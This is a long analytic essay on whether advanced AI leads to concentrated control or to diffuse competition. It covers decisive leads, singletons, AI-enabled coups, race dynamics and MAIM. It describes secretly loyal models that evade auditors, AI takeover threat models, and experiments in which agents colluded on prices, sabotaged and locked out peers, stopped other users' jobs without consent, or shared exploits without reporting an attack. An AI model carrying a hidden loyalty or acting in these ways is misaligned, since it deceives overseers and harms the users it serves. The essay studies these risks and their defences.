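*The Free World Must Prevail* argues that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons. The comparison supports the claim less than it seems to, because the United States never turned its nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 into control of the world. Bostrom thinks it may have had a decisive military advantage in those years, or been able to get one, but that conquest would have done almost unthinkable moral, economic, political and human damage. He expects conquest to do less damage as the lead grows, until a country could disarm everyone else without killing anybody.

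Getting that far might require weapons, robots and factories, which take longer to build than software takes to improve. In *AI 2027*, the intelligence explosion happens in 2027 and the rapid growth of factories and robots in 2028. Suppose that software levels off after a very fast takeoff, and that a rival reaches the same level six months after the leader. Each then builds robots, doubling its total every year. By the same formula as before, the leader has only 1.4 times as many robots as the rival, even if its software was 64 times as capable for a while. A fast software takeoff therefore won't by itself give the leader an overwhelming army, because physical power grows only as fast as factories can build it.

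A leader might be able to win through computers alone. It could break into its rivals' systems, or take over their chips and use them to improve its own AI further. UK AISI says that two models released in April 2026 made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it had seen since testing began. This kind of advantage could work within the six months the leader has. But the targets could disconnect their machines or prepare software that becomes useless once someone seizes it, and *Paths to singleton* argues that such measures would make conquest worth much less. A successful break-in also might not disable nuclear weapons or the people in charge of them.

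Other actors could also join forces against the leader. *Paths to singleton* notes that a coalition might punish anyone who seizes resources by force. Christiano thought that an economically dominant company was more likely to have its assets confiscated than to conquer anyone, and Bostrom expects governments to nationalise any project on their territory that they think is close to a takeoff. These responses take time to organise, so a very fast takeoff helps the leader. But states that see a takeoff coming might sabotage the leader before it ends.

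Control of the capability might also be spread across many actors. Grace points out that an AI could be worth more than all human work combined and still give nobody a strategic advantage, because different people would control its copies. A company that sells its AI to thousands of organisations earns a lot of money, but its customers direct the copies.

This is the weakest part of Bostrom's argument. It requires either a way to win without much physical force or a lead long enough to build that force before rivals do.

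### A decisive lead after a slow takeoff

In 2019, Kokotajlo argued that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage even in a slow takeoff, and gave this a chance of at least 30%. He started from Christiano's description of the future as like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo claimed that at several points in the previous 300 years, a country 30 years ahead of the rest of the world could have conquered it. Iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. He also thought the Germany of 1939 could have beaten everyone in 1910.

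If progress were 10 times as fast, a lead of three years should be enough to be decisive, and at 100 times, about four months should be. Leads of that length are fairly common in technology. Britain tried and failed to keep its early industrial methods secret, but those secrets had decades to leak out of a whole economy, whereas an AI company would have to guard its own for only a few years.

One reader replied that the German tanks would have run out of fuel, because the industry of 1910 couldn't have kept a modern army supplied. The reader also noted that the United States lost politically in Afghanistan despite technology decades ahead of its opponents'. Christiano objected that a company that hoards its discoveries gives up the income from selling them and loses access to other companies' technology, so it would fall behind competitors that trade. He agreed that a major power could pull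 ahead and win a war, and that this would take less time if progress accelerated.

In his review, Kokotajlo then identified a more serious mistake himself, which was that he had confused leads measured in ideas with leads measured in time. Suppose the world produces 100 important ideas a year, so a 30-year lead is 3,000 ideas and a three-year lead is 300. When progress becomes ten times as fast, the world produces 3,000 ideas in three years, which is why a three-year lead looks sufficient. But a project that was three years ahead still has only 300 secret ideas, and the world now produces that many in less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the project needs ten times as many secret ideas.

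Whether a fast takeoff gives one actor a decisive lead depends on how much of the leader's progress is its own. If the leader and its rival are compared to two cars, the second car stays three seconds behind the first because each relies entirely on its own engine. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, this is like a strong wind pushing both cars, and the time gap shrinks dramatically. Kokotajlo concluded that his original argument was wrong and that the corrected version supports nearly the opposite conclusion, because a takeoff spread among many actors tends to shorten leads.

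He still thought one company would probably gain a decisive strategic advantage if it did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. The invented numbers above allow a rough check. If the company keeps all its discoveries secret and nobody else makes them independently, it adds 300 secret ideas a year when progress is ten times as fast as before. At that rate, it takes nine years to go from 300 secret ideas to 3,000. If progress is a hundred times as fast as before, it takes about 11 months.

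The world produces 9,000 ideas in both cases, so the number the leader keeps secret depends on how much progress occurs during the takeoff and what share of it the leader keeps to itself. Speed matters indirectly, because a company that can keep its secrets for 11 months may not be able to do so for nine years. A 30% share looks sufficient only near the faster end of Kokotajlo's range, unless the leader's share grows during the takeoff.

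Kokotajlo's other route depends less on research. He imagines a company taking over the American government through lobbying, activism and "maybe some skullduggery" rather than by fighting it, probably after the company's own AI has taken over the company. Replying to a comment on Grace's post, he cited as a precedent the Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru, in which a few hundred men twice defeated empires of millions. Other commenters pointed out that the Spanish owed much of their success to disease, hostages and large numbers of local allies. Kokotajlo answered that an AI would have allies too, and might win by advising one side in a war between human factions.

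The conquests show that a small group can gain control of a much larger society without first outproducing it. They are weaker evidence about AI companies, which work inside states that can inspect, tax and nationalise them. But if a takeover from within is possible, a slow takeoff gives a company more time to attempt it and everyone else more time to notice.

### What depends on speed

The clearest effect of takeoff speed is that the faster capability doubles, the larger the advantage a leader gets from a head start of a given length. The head start comes from differences in talent, computing power and luck, and can be long or short at any speed.

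Whether rivals can catch up depends partly on the speed of the takeoff, because spying, hiring and buying chips all take time. It also depends on how well the leader protects its models, what governments allow rivals to buy, and how much research the leader does alone. Whether the leader can turn capability into power depends mostly on what the AI can do without factories, who controls the copies of it, and whether others unite in time. Of these three factors, a fast takeoff clearly makes only uniting in time harder for the leader's opponents.

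The capability gap between rivals depends as much on the time lag between them as on the doubling time, so a fast takeoff with a short lag can leave them no further apart than a slower takeoff with a longer one. A company three weeks behind when capability doubles every month has about the same disadvantage as one four months behind when it doubles every six months.

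## Concentrated control: its forms, causes and dangers

A company with a long lead in AI doesn't necessarily decide how people use it. *Distinguishing ways AI can be “concentrated”* separates development (building the best models), services (running them and selling access) and control (deciding what tasks they do). It finds clear signs that development is concentrating in a few companies and moderately strong evidence that services are too. Control looks more diffuse because so many users direct the models.

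### One developer, millions of users

Suppose one company trains all the leading models. It rents 95 million running copies to customers and keeps 5 million for its own work. The company has a monopoly on development and services, but its customers direct 95% of the AI labour. Some customers may use that labour to investigate the company or lobby for its break-up.

A commenter on the essay objected that such control can be taken away, because whoever has the hardware and software can cut everyone else off. The commenter expected that to happen during a takeoff. The reply compared AI to the servers that Amazon rents out. Amazon could take them back, but it needs the rent and has no use for all those machines. Contracts and laws could also protect people who rent AI, much as they protect people who keep money in a bank.

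The reply holds only while the company needs its customers and has to obey the courts. If customers' rent pays for the electricity and the debt on the chips, the company would soon ruin itself by seizing all 100 million copies. But an intelligence explosion could make the copies worth more to the company as researchers than customers would pay to rent them, and a government could order the company to hand them over.

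The customers also have to accept whatever the company trained into the model. If the model secretly favours the company, all 95 million copies will favour it, whatever tasks the customers choose. The essay would say that it was a mistake to think the customers were in control. That is consistent, but it means we can't tell who has control by counting users. A better test is whether the company, or a government giving it orders, could stop millions of users from doing something they badly wanted to do.

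### The singleton

The extreme case is a singleton, which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". The agency could prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy, and it would have effective control over major features of its domain, such as taxes and the division of territory.

Bostrom's examples of a singleton include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a superintelligent machine. By his definition, a company would qualify if no government could tax, regulate or disarm it against its will. A treaty body would also qualify if it could enforce its decisions on its strongest members, which the United Nations can't do. Bostrom thinks a singleton could form without a headquarters if all advanced cultures came to share the same basic values and acted on them together.

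Bostrom (1998) wrote in *Singleton and programming* that a singleton "does not imply a unity of mind". It could contain as many people with conflicting aims as a liberal democracy does. A machine singleton might do little more than keep the peace, and people might hardly notice it in daily life. But a company that controlled all the best AI would not be a singleton if a nuclear-armed state could still threaten it.

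Bostrom thinks that life from Earth will more likely than not form a singleton eventually, partly because human societies have grown from bands to chiefdoms, states and international organisations. This trend is weak evidence about the last step, to a singleton, because societies often merged to compete with their neighbours, and the world as a whole has no neighbours to compete with.

### What would keep control concentrated

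High training costs keep most newcomers out, and the company with the most revenue can best afford the next training run. But rivals can borrow, as AI companies do now, so high costs alone don't protect a leader for long. *Paths to singleton* describes when reinvesting earnings could keep a leader ahead. Normally, further research eventually costs more than it earns. A leader that reaches that point has no reason to go further, so the others catch up. If research into better AI always earned more than any other investment, the leader would reinvest everything it earned in that research. Rivals might then never catch up, provided that returns kept increasing and the projects either couldn't borrow or had outgrown the available capital.

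Secrecy about internal models makes them harder to copy and keeps the public from opposing something it doesn't know about. Hadshar, in *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, adds that people may come to depend on AI advisers that subtly favour the companies that built them. Secrecy also makes it harder to recruit the best researchers, who want to join the most impressive project and have to know which one that is, but this problem disappears once AI does the research.

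A government that favours one AI project can even shut down that project's competitors. In a scenario Hadshar invented, the US government merges all American AI development in about 2029 under a secret council of officials and executives. One company gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's AI advisers. By 2032, AI companies generate most federal tax revenue. When the president tries to block that company's merger with a rival, the council's models predict economic collapse, and the president's proposal is quietly dropped. In an 80,000 Hours interview, Hadshar describes a similar outcome in which people still vote and get richer, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment behind the scenes.

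The least precedented cause of concentrated control is that AI could replace the people whose cooperation rulers need. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) cites the political scientist Milan Svolik on why rulers both need and fear their armed forces. An army strong enough to protect a ruler can also remove one, so some rulers divide it into rival forces. Rulers also need the cooperation of civilians. In the podcast interview *46 - Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (AXRP, 2025), Davidson mentions a military regime in Ghana that faced such widespread dissatisfaction that it handed power back to a more democratic government.

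If AI could do the work of soldiers, officials and everyone else, strikes wouldn't stop anything. Governments would lose a selfish reason to look after their citizens, who currently pay more tax when healthy and productive. Owners of railways and oilfields have also benefited from high entry costs, secrecy and friendly governments, but they have always needed a workforce. Hadshar notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million to run.

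### AI-enabled coups

The best-known account of how someone might exploit this is *AI-enabled coups* by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025). They argue that a head of state, a military official or the leader of an AI project could seize power, even in an established democracy, using AI that surpasses top human experts at skills such as strategy, weapons design and hacking.

Davidson explains ordinary military coups with a theory from Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers don't want to fight one another, so they side with whoever they expect to win. Plotters seize a radio station and announce that the army supports them, and if nobody contradicts them, the army does come to support them. Even a tenth of an army can succeed this way. Military coups almost never happen in mature democracies, where soldiers expect one another to obey the law. In an executive coup, by contrast, an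 elected leader removes the checks on the office one by one, as happened in Venezuela.

AI could weaken that protection in three ways. One is to make AI systems openly loyal to a single person. A president could have military robots programmed to obey the commander-in-chief, which Davidson thinks might be entirely legal today. Loyalty from a tenth of the robots could be enough if the rest did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

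Another route to concentrated control is to give AI a secret loyalty. The head of an AI company could direct its AI researchers to train a model that covertly serves him. That model would pass the loyalty on to its successors, until the armed forces were using systems descended from it. According to *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (2026), researchers can already train open-weight models to have secret loyalties that auditors miss when they see only the models' answers. But the loyalty would still have to survive later training and military testing.

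The third is exclusive access. A few people with far better AI than anyone else could use it to plan their campaign, write propaganda, hack into military systems or design new weapons. They would need few human helpers, so fewer people could expose them.

A company's leaders have exclusive access to its models by default, but they would have to hide any loyalty they trained into one. If the company kept a copy of that model, a new test might reveal the hidden loyalty five years later. A president could act openly and claim legitimate reasons, but would have to take exclusive access from the companies.

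To prevent this, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend audits for hidden loyalties, monitoring of how people use AI, openness about what it can do, and security against insiders who might tamper with its training. Hadshar's profile also recommends training AI to follow the law, and sharing the best systems with Congress and auditors when wider release would be unsafe. Davidson also suggests that armed forces buy AI from at least two companies. One company's system could steer a robot while the other's could shut it down, so a plotter would have to corrupt both. A powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards, but not those that can be removed only with another party's consent, such as government oversight of a company.

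There are good reasons to doubt that a company could carry out such a coup. Armed forces would use hundreds of specialised systems rather than copies of one model, and people who already worry about Chinese sabotage would inspect them. Davidson accepts that secretly controlling all these systems might be impossible.

*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that secret loyalties are easier to defend against than AI that develops bad goals by accident. Defenders can list the likely beneficiaries, perhaps 25 senior officials and executives, and test a model for loyalty to each. They can also have other companies' models check its work, since one plotter is unlikely to have corrupted them all. According to the essay, this second check fails if one company pulls far ahead, which is more likely than not. The defence would then be weakest when that company had the most to gain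 from a coup.

Davidson's interviewer, Daniel Filan, thought plotters might be deterred by the fear of an AI takeover. A company that can give an AI a hidden goal has to worry that the AI also has a hidden goal of its own. The head of an AI company already has a comfortable life, and might find even a one-in-twenty chance of helping an AI take over too high. Davidson answered that companies releasing powerful models will already have accepted some risk of an AI takeover. But he agreed that plotters would probably have to spread their AI faster than they otherwise would, and that companies worried about misalignment would hesitate to do so.

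Filan also objected that AI which always follows the law could make countries too stable, since the United States began with an illegal secession. Today, nobody has to decide in advance what the army would do if California declared independence, but an automated army's response would be set in its software. Davidson conceded that even a careful version of this safeguard might lock in too much. He raised the possibility of having AI follow its best prediction of how Supreme Court judges acting in good faith would rule.

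A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* objected that a human takeover could do more good than harm by preventing an AI takeover. Suppose a human takeover would destroy 10% of the future's value and an AI takeover would destroy all of it. If a human takeover rules out an AI takeover, and is equally likely whether or not an AI takeover would otherwise happen, it preserves more value than it destroys, in expectation, when the chance of an AI takeover is above 10%.

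The reply was that the risks of a human coup and an AI takeover are linked. A plotter has to trust AI with the means to seize power and can't use people to supervise it, since most people would oppose the plot. Human coups would therefore succeed mainly where AI was obedient and a takeover by it was already unlikely. Such a coup would reduce the future's value by 10% while doing very little to prevent an AI takeover. This reply is persuasive unless, as another comment suggested, misaligned AI would keep a human ruler in place for a while because the ruler was useful to it.

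Davidson told AXRP that the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States was 10%, but called the number "very made up". He thinks the risk is higher in China and Russia, where leaders have already removed most of the checks on their power.

Taking over one country also falls short of controlling the world, but Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think the best way to attempt world control might be to start with the country that leads in AI. As long as power in the United States is spread out, American companies compete to sell AI abroad, which keeps prices down and shares the benefits with other countries. A dictator could force the companies to charge those countries as much as they could pay, and use the proceeds to increase America's lead.

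### From first project to world government

Control of the world could also pass to one project without a coup. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note its author describes as work in progress, argues that the first project to build AGI might become a world government without anyone planning it.

The argument assumes the project can make its AI do what the project wants. The project then has to decide whose instructions the AI should follow when its written rules are unclear or need changing, and the obvious answer is the project's own governing board. If a large intelligence explosion follows, the board will control systems that could automate almost the whole economy, disarm other powers without bloodshed and prevent anyone else from building superintelligence. The board would decide whether to give power back, for instance by releasing the model to everyone.

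How concentrated control becomes depends on how fast and how long progress continues, how much the project needs outsiders such as chip makers, and who runs it. A private company is the least likely to govern the world, because its own government could take it over. A national project doesn't face that risk, but other countries could threaten war, or withhold parts needed to make chips, until it shared its model. An alliance that included the whole chip supply chain would be the hardest to stop.

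Like Bostrom's case for a decisive lead, the argument assumes that greater capability would bring power, which is uncertain. Forethought says only that nobody can rule out a large enough explosion. But if one is possible, the project's internal rules could become the world's constitution, and companies don't design their rules for that role.

Forethought therefore suggests, without much confidence, that a coalition of democratic governments should run the project. Other countries should receive large benefits and credible promises that the coalition will respect their sovereignty. Each member would have a fixed share of the votes, roughly reflecting its size, because with one vote per person a country could seize power by creating vast numbers of digital citizens. Forethought acknowledges that fixed shares would become unfair as real populations changed.

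The note's case for leaving out other countries is weaker. It says that moving from one ruler to a hundred million voters increases the number of people represented 10^8-fold, while including everyone on Earth adds only about another factor of ten. By that reasoning, expanding a dictatorship from one person to ten would be worth as much as extending the vote from 800 million people to eight billion. The note makes a better practical point, that the United States would be unlikely to accept a global democracy and that pushing for one might lead it to go ahead alone.

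However, democratic control might not last even if democracies took the lead in AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) discusses plans in which a group of democracies gets ahead and then presses everyone else to accept limits on AI. It warns that any group controlling superintelligence would be too powerful for political checks and balances to restrain.

### The case for concentration

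Bostrom's main argument for a singleton is that it could solve problems, such as arms races, that many independent powers might never solve. A sole AI developer could stop for six months to test a model, but a company with a rival four months behind would lose its lead if it did the same. Hadshar counts this among the possible benefits of concentrated power, because competition is a major reason to expect companies to neglect safety.

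A dangerous technology is also less likely to be misused when fewer groups have it. If a hundred groups had AI that could help design a biological weapon, and each had a 1% chance of misusing it each year, there would be a 63% chance each year that at least one did. With only one group the chance would be 1%, though a group that also controlled all the defences could do far more damage.

These benefits would come only after one actor had won. Hadshar points out that the struggle to win could make everyone more reckless, because losing would mean losing everything. Forethought expects excluded countries to consider stealing the model, cutting corners on safety or launching a military strike. Hadshar also thinks regulation, international agreements and better safety methods might reduce the same dangers without putting anyone in charge of the world.

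### Corruption and value lock-in

A badly governed country today faces pressure from outside. Competitors overtake it, its people leave, foreign ideas and technology reach it, and in the worst cases other states invade. Bostrom warns that none of this would happen to a bad singleton. A good one might preserve a variety of societies within itself to reduce the danger, but nobody could make it do so.

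Hadshar gives two reasons to expect bad rulers. People willing to seize power are likely to have other bad traits, and even well-meaning rulers have little reason to consider anyone else's interests once their position is secure. She cites the Khmer Rouge as an example of unchecked power. They murdered a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979. But rulers who feared no rivals might have less reason to repress people, and AI could make everyone rich if the rulers allowed it. Hadshar doesn't find this very reassuring, and she is right not to, because people's welfare would still depend on the rulers' character.

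Even rulers of good character could cause value lock-in, in which one group's values govern the future so firmly that later generations can't change them. Dictatorships often weaken when the dictator dies, but AI could go on enforcing a dead ruler's wishes indefinitely. People would have no labour to withhold, no army to join and no foreign power to help them, so they couldn't overthrow the regime. If the Romans had been able to lock in their values, slavery might still be universal. Rulers with sincere but mistaken values could do similar harm, since they would hear fewer objections and see fewer alternatives tried elsewhere.

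*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that concentrated control alone doesn't show that people would be permanently disempowered, and that anyone who predicts this has to explain why the available ways of correcting mistakes would fail. An automated army and workforce would be much of the explanation, because concentrated control of AI development is easier to correct while the government, the army and the economy still depend on people.

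The benefits of concentration may be needed only for a while, but the dangers of lock-in come from its permanence. Forethought therefore proposes a temporary arrangement that members would have to renegotiate after a fixed number of years, as the countries behind the satellite organisation Intelsat did. But a project that had become a singleton could ignore the deadline. To enforce it, the members would have to keep control of something the project couldn't replace or seize, and there might be very little of that if the project had a superintelligent AI.

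## Diffuse competition: its stability, benefits and dangers

If dozens of companies and states had AI of comparable strength, none of them could lock in its values by itself. That protection would last only as long as the balance between them.

### Whether the balance would hold

Capability spreads when developers release open weights, which they can't take back, and when rivals imitate whatever works. It also spreads as training gets cheaper. If the main stage of training becomes 2.5 times as efficient each year, as one estimate cited earlier suggests, a training run that costs $1 billion today will cost $64 million in three years, even if chips get no cheaper.

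But falling costs only make a fixed level of ability cheap, while a balance of power depends on relative ability. In three years, many groups may be able to afford what only the leaders can do now. That matters a great deal for misuse, but much less for whether the leaders can dictate to everyone else, because the leaders will have more capable AI by then.

The balance could end without conflict. Companies might merge to share the cost of training, and states might pool their projects. Each combination could look harmless, but together they would leave fewer independent actors.

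One actor could also try to conquer the rest. The essay *Multipolar AI is Underrated* favours a world of many AI powers but accepts that repeated takeover attempts would keep it unstable. It adds that rivals might attack first if they merely thought a takeover was likely.

Even if the actors stay separate, their AI systems could collude. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game in which three to eight AI agents sold the same product and each tried to maximise its own profit. Agents with a private channel agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Agents without one still matched prices to the penny by watching a public listings board. Ten rival companies that let similar models set their prices could therefore act like a monopoly. Worse, AI systems owned by rivals could cooperate against all their owners.

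Even a small annual risk adds up. If the balance of power had a 1% chance each year of collapsing into permanent control by one actor, it would have a 50% chance of lasting 69 years. But if that annual chance halved every ten years as institutions improved, the total risk of collapse would be only about 18%, however long one waited. Diffuse competition can therefore last if the danger keeps shrinking. A singleton is better placed to last because, by definition, it can stop challengers.

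### Checks, second chances and defence

*Multipolar AI is Underrated* argues that a world with many powers would have no single point of failure. Many powers would also test AI more thoroughly, since the public often finds flaws that a developer's own testers miss. Companies could use their models to check each other's models, as some proposals for preventing coups require.

These checks work only if the systems don't all fail in the same way. When Anthropic started 30 copies of a model on the same programming project, 18 gave their branch of the code the same name. Agents also may not report one another. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses a swarm of OpenAI agents that shared exploits on a message board and carried out an attack. According to the paper, there is no known evidence that any of them tried to report or stop it. Agents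 from a rival company might have acted differently, but we can't assume that they would have.

Having more developers also makes it more likely that at least one of them builds a well-aligned AI. Suppose that each of five developers independently has a 70% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 99.8%, which is the relevant figure if well-aligned systems can contain the others. If a single bad system can cause a catastrophe, all five need to succeed, and the chance of that is only 17%. Developers who copy one another's methods also copy their mistakes, so their outcomes are no longer independent and both figures move towards 70%.

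Bad systems are easier to contain if defence is easier than attack. In 2023 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed that people speed up technologies that protect them without putting anyone in charge, such as vaccines, air filtration and secure software. He calls this d/acc, where the "d" stands for "defensive" and "decentralised", among other things. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* gives the example of seL4, an operating-system core that allows each component only the access it needs. Mathematical proofs show that it keeps components apart, and vehicles and other autonomous systems that used it withstood a hacking challenge run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

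Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang object in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that attackers often have the advantage. An engineered pathogen could spread before anyone developed a treatment, and operators of power and water systems sometimes leave software flaws unfixed for decades. Hendrycks and his coauthors accept that frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser, is more resilient. They would widely share technologies that favour defence, and restrict those that favour attack and could cause a catastrophe.

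Buterin's programme is therefore most promising for defending software that its owners can update quickly. It is weaker against biological weapons, because people have to make vaccines and install filters, and a fast takeoff would leave less time for that.

### The race to cut safety

Competition can make every developer less careful than it wants to be. Suppose two developers are racing to build superintelligence, and each can be careful or rush. A careful project has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a rushed one has a 20% chance. A developer that rushes always beats a careful one, and if both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. Only the winner's system can cause a catastrophe. To each developer, winning safely is worth 100, a safe win by the rival is worth 20, and a catastrophe is worth 0.

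| Developer's choice | Its expected payoff if the rival is careful | Its expected payoff if the rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Be careful | 59 | 16 |
| Rush | 80 | 48 |

Each developer does better by rushing, whatever its rival does, so both rush and get 48 each. They would have got 59 each if both had been careful.

The result depends on how bad it is to lose. If a rival's safe win is worth 80 to the loser, perhaps because the winner will share the benefits, two careful developers get 88 each and neither gains by rushing. But a developer that expects its rival to rush gets 72 by rushing too and only 64 by being careful, so distrust alone can start a race. More competitors also make rushing more tempting. If five developers are all careful, each can expect 82, only slightly more than the 80 it would get by rushing.

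Governments might accept a high risk for similar reasons. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", and think officials could tolerate a double-digit percentage chance of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind. By comparison, before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million.

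The table leaves out laws, lawsuits and customers who avoid unsafe products, all of which make rushing less attractive. It also represents only a single race. Developers that release many models can punish a rival for cutting corners, which gives each of them a reason to be careful. A fast takeoff would weaken this reason because there would be fewer releases before the decisive one.

AI might help developers make agreements they can trust. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* describes programs that read each other's code to check how the other will respond before cooperating. But ordinary communication wasn't enough to keep agents cooperating in Anthropic's repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game with the same structure as the table. The agents settled on the same strategy and all betrayed one another at the same moment.

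### Losing influence without a coup

Competition could also harm people even if every AI did what its developer intended. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that humanity could permanently lose its influence without a coup or a sudden jump in AI capability. According to Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Kulveit and colleagues expect this to happen in the economy, culture and the state together.

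A company that lets AI make its decisions outperforms one that waits for people, so other companies follow. As wages disappear, people lose economic influence, and governments that no longer need their labour have less reason to listen to them. AI also produces more and more of what people read and watch, which changes what they want and what they are willing to defend. Each loss makes the others harder to reverse. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a similar process, in which every step saves time or money until people can't switch the AI off without losing their livelihoods.

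The process is gradual only compared with a sudden takeover. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* likens it to a slow takeoff, which could last only a few years.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, suggests how individual habits could contribute. A person can act on their own values and still have a badly distorted picture of reality. If teams of people and AI outperform people working alone, competition will favour those teams even if the AI distorts what the people in them believe or value.

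*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that convincing accounts of gradual disempowerment either require misaligned AI or end with a few people in charge. People would lose their wages, but those who own capital would still receive income from it, could have AI invest it for them, and would choose which culture to pay for. The few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers what was about to happen, and would have strong reasons to agree to stop it. The essay's rough guess is that, if developers solve alignment, the disempowerment of everyone is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

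One answer is that people can keep formal power after they stop making the decisions. Britain's tax authority collects revenue in the King's name, but the King doesn't decide how to spend it. Similarly, an AI that served the government as an institution might leave the government's human leaders to approve whatever it proposed, while one that served a leader personally could make that leader a dictator. But the comparison with kings also supports the sceptics, because kings lost much of their power through rebellions and executions, which almost everyone noticed.

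The argument about a few dozen leaders is strongest if control is already concentrated. The same essay also makes the strongest case it can for gradual disempowerment, using a scenario with about 20 leading AI companies and several rival blocs. In this scenario, companies sell AI that flatters its users, people come to accept AI pursuing worthless goals of its own, and those who object deploy less AI and fall behind. The essay describes this version as more convincing than expected. Stopping would require more actors to agree if power were spread more evenly.

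Better advisers might not be enough to produce that agreement. In a comment on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of the paper's authors says that even fully aligned personal AIs might not solve such problems. If neighbouring states in an arms race all had AI diplomats, the diplomats might negotiate peace or race to make threats they couldn't withdraw. The author isn't certain, and thinks the outcome depends on whether cooperation gets easier or harder when everyone becomes smarter together.

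Jedlička makes a different objection, that these scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse. In reality people notice what is happening to them, organise and fight back, and the expectation of powerful AI could cause social upheaval before the AI arrives. This is a good reason to doubt that people would lose power smoothly, but resistance would have to come while they still had votes that counted or labour to withhold.

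### Experiments on groups of AI agents

Several experiments in 2026 tested how AI agents behave in groups. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. In one task, the single agent and the team each wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Catching 95% of cases would have cost at least $1,445 per patient, so no program could meet both goals, and the results showed which goal the agent and the team each sacrificed.

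The teams sacrificed more safety than single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 but only about 1 for the weaker Sonnet 4.6. On another task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A model's ability and its behaviour when working alone were therefore poor guides to how it would behave in a team.

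The main cause in the sepsis task was that nobody took responsibility for the whole program. Statistically, whether any agent tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it accounted for 84% of the gap. Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for safety and have the manager write down the safety requirements.

Those agents shared a goal. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, came closer to competition by giving each agent a different user to serve. Across 77 scenarios, the agents had to share something scarce, such as a clinic's calendar or a computing budget. In the computing scenarios, 4 to 16 researchers wanted more than the budget allowed. The table gives the value of the completed work as a share of the best possible result.

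| Arrangement | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One agent serves everyone | 64% | 32% |
| Each user has an agent, and the agents can talk | 30% | 12% |
| Each user has an agent, but the agents can't talk | 7% | 2% |

Larger groups did worse partly because many agents never acted. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% in groups of 4 to 10% in groups of 16. Agents based on OpenAI and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, whereas Opus 5 agents never did. These interventions often raised the total value of the work, but the users whose jobs were stopped would probably have objected.

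With better rules, teams could outperform a single agent. In the clinic, where agents had to find urgent appointments in a full calendar, Opus 5 teams succeeded in 70.5% of cases, compared with 84.3% for a single agent serving everyone. The strongest set of instructions, which included booking a same-day visit before ending the call, raised the teams' success rate to 95.3%.

Anthropic tested open conflict by telling three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, without telling them about each other. Each agent soon assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose, and began to sabotage their work and lock them out. Across 120 runs per model, Mythos 5 agents reached a truce 98% of the time, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

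Similar agents can also fail without conflict. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine identical agents chose between two services that together could complete eight jobs. After they learned that one service had worked for someone else, sometimes all nine chose it and left the other idle. If each had chosen that service with 81% probability, they would have completed 7.29 jobs on average.

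These experiments are only weak evidence about rival companies and states. The agents mostly ran on copies of one model, for hours at most, without courts, reputations or a history of dealing with one another. The single agent in *Worse Together* also knew everyone's needs and had no interests of its own, which makes central control look better than it would be under a real government or monopoly with less information and its own aims. The experiments are more relevant to a world in which rivals leave their daily decisions to similar AI systems. They suggest that, in such a world, good behaviour by each system won't guarantee a good result for the group, and that clear rules and responsibilities can help a great deal.

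### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

States might try to preserve the balance by threatening to sabotage anyone who tries to break it. Hendrycks and colleagues expect this because a state that builds superintelligence may dominate the others if it keeps control of the AI, and the AI may destroy everyone if it doesn't. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

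A state could begin with spying and covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb data centres or threaten other targets. Defence would be difficult, because underground data centres take three to five times as long to build as ordinary ones and rivals could sabotage them during construction. Hendrycks and colleagues think MAIM already describes relations between the leading AI powers. They propose that states make it safer by agreeing in advance which actions provoke which responses, building data centres far from cities, and allowing inspections.

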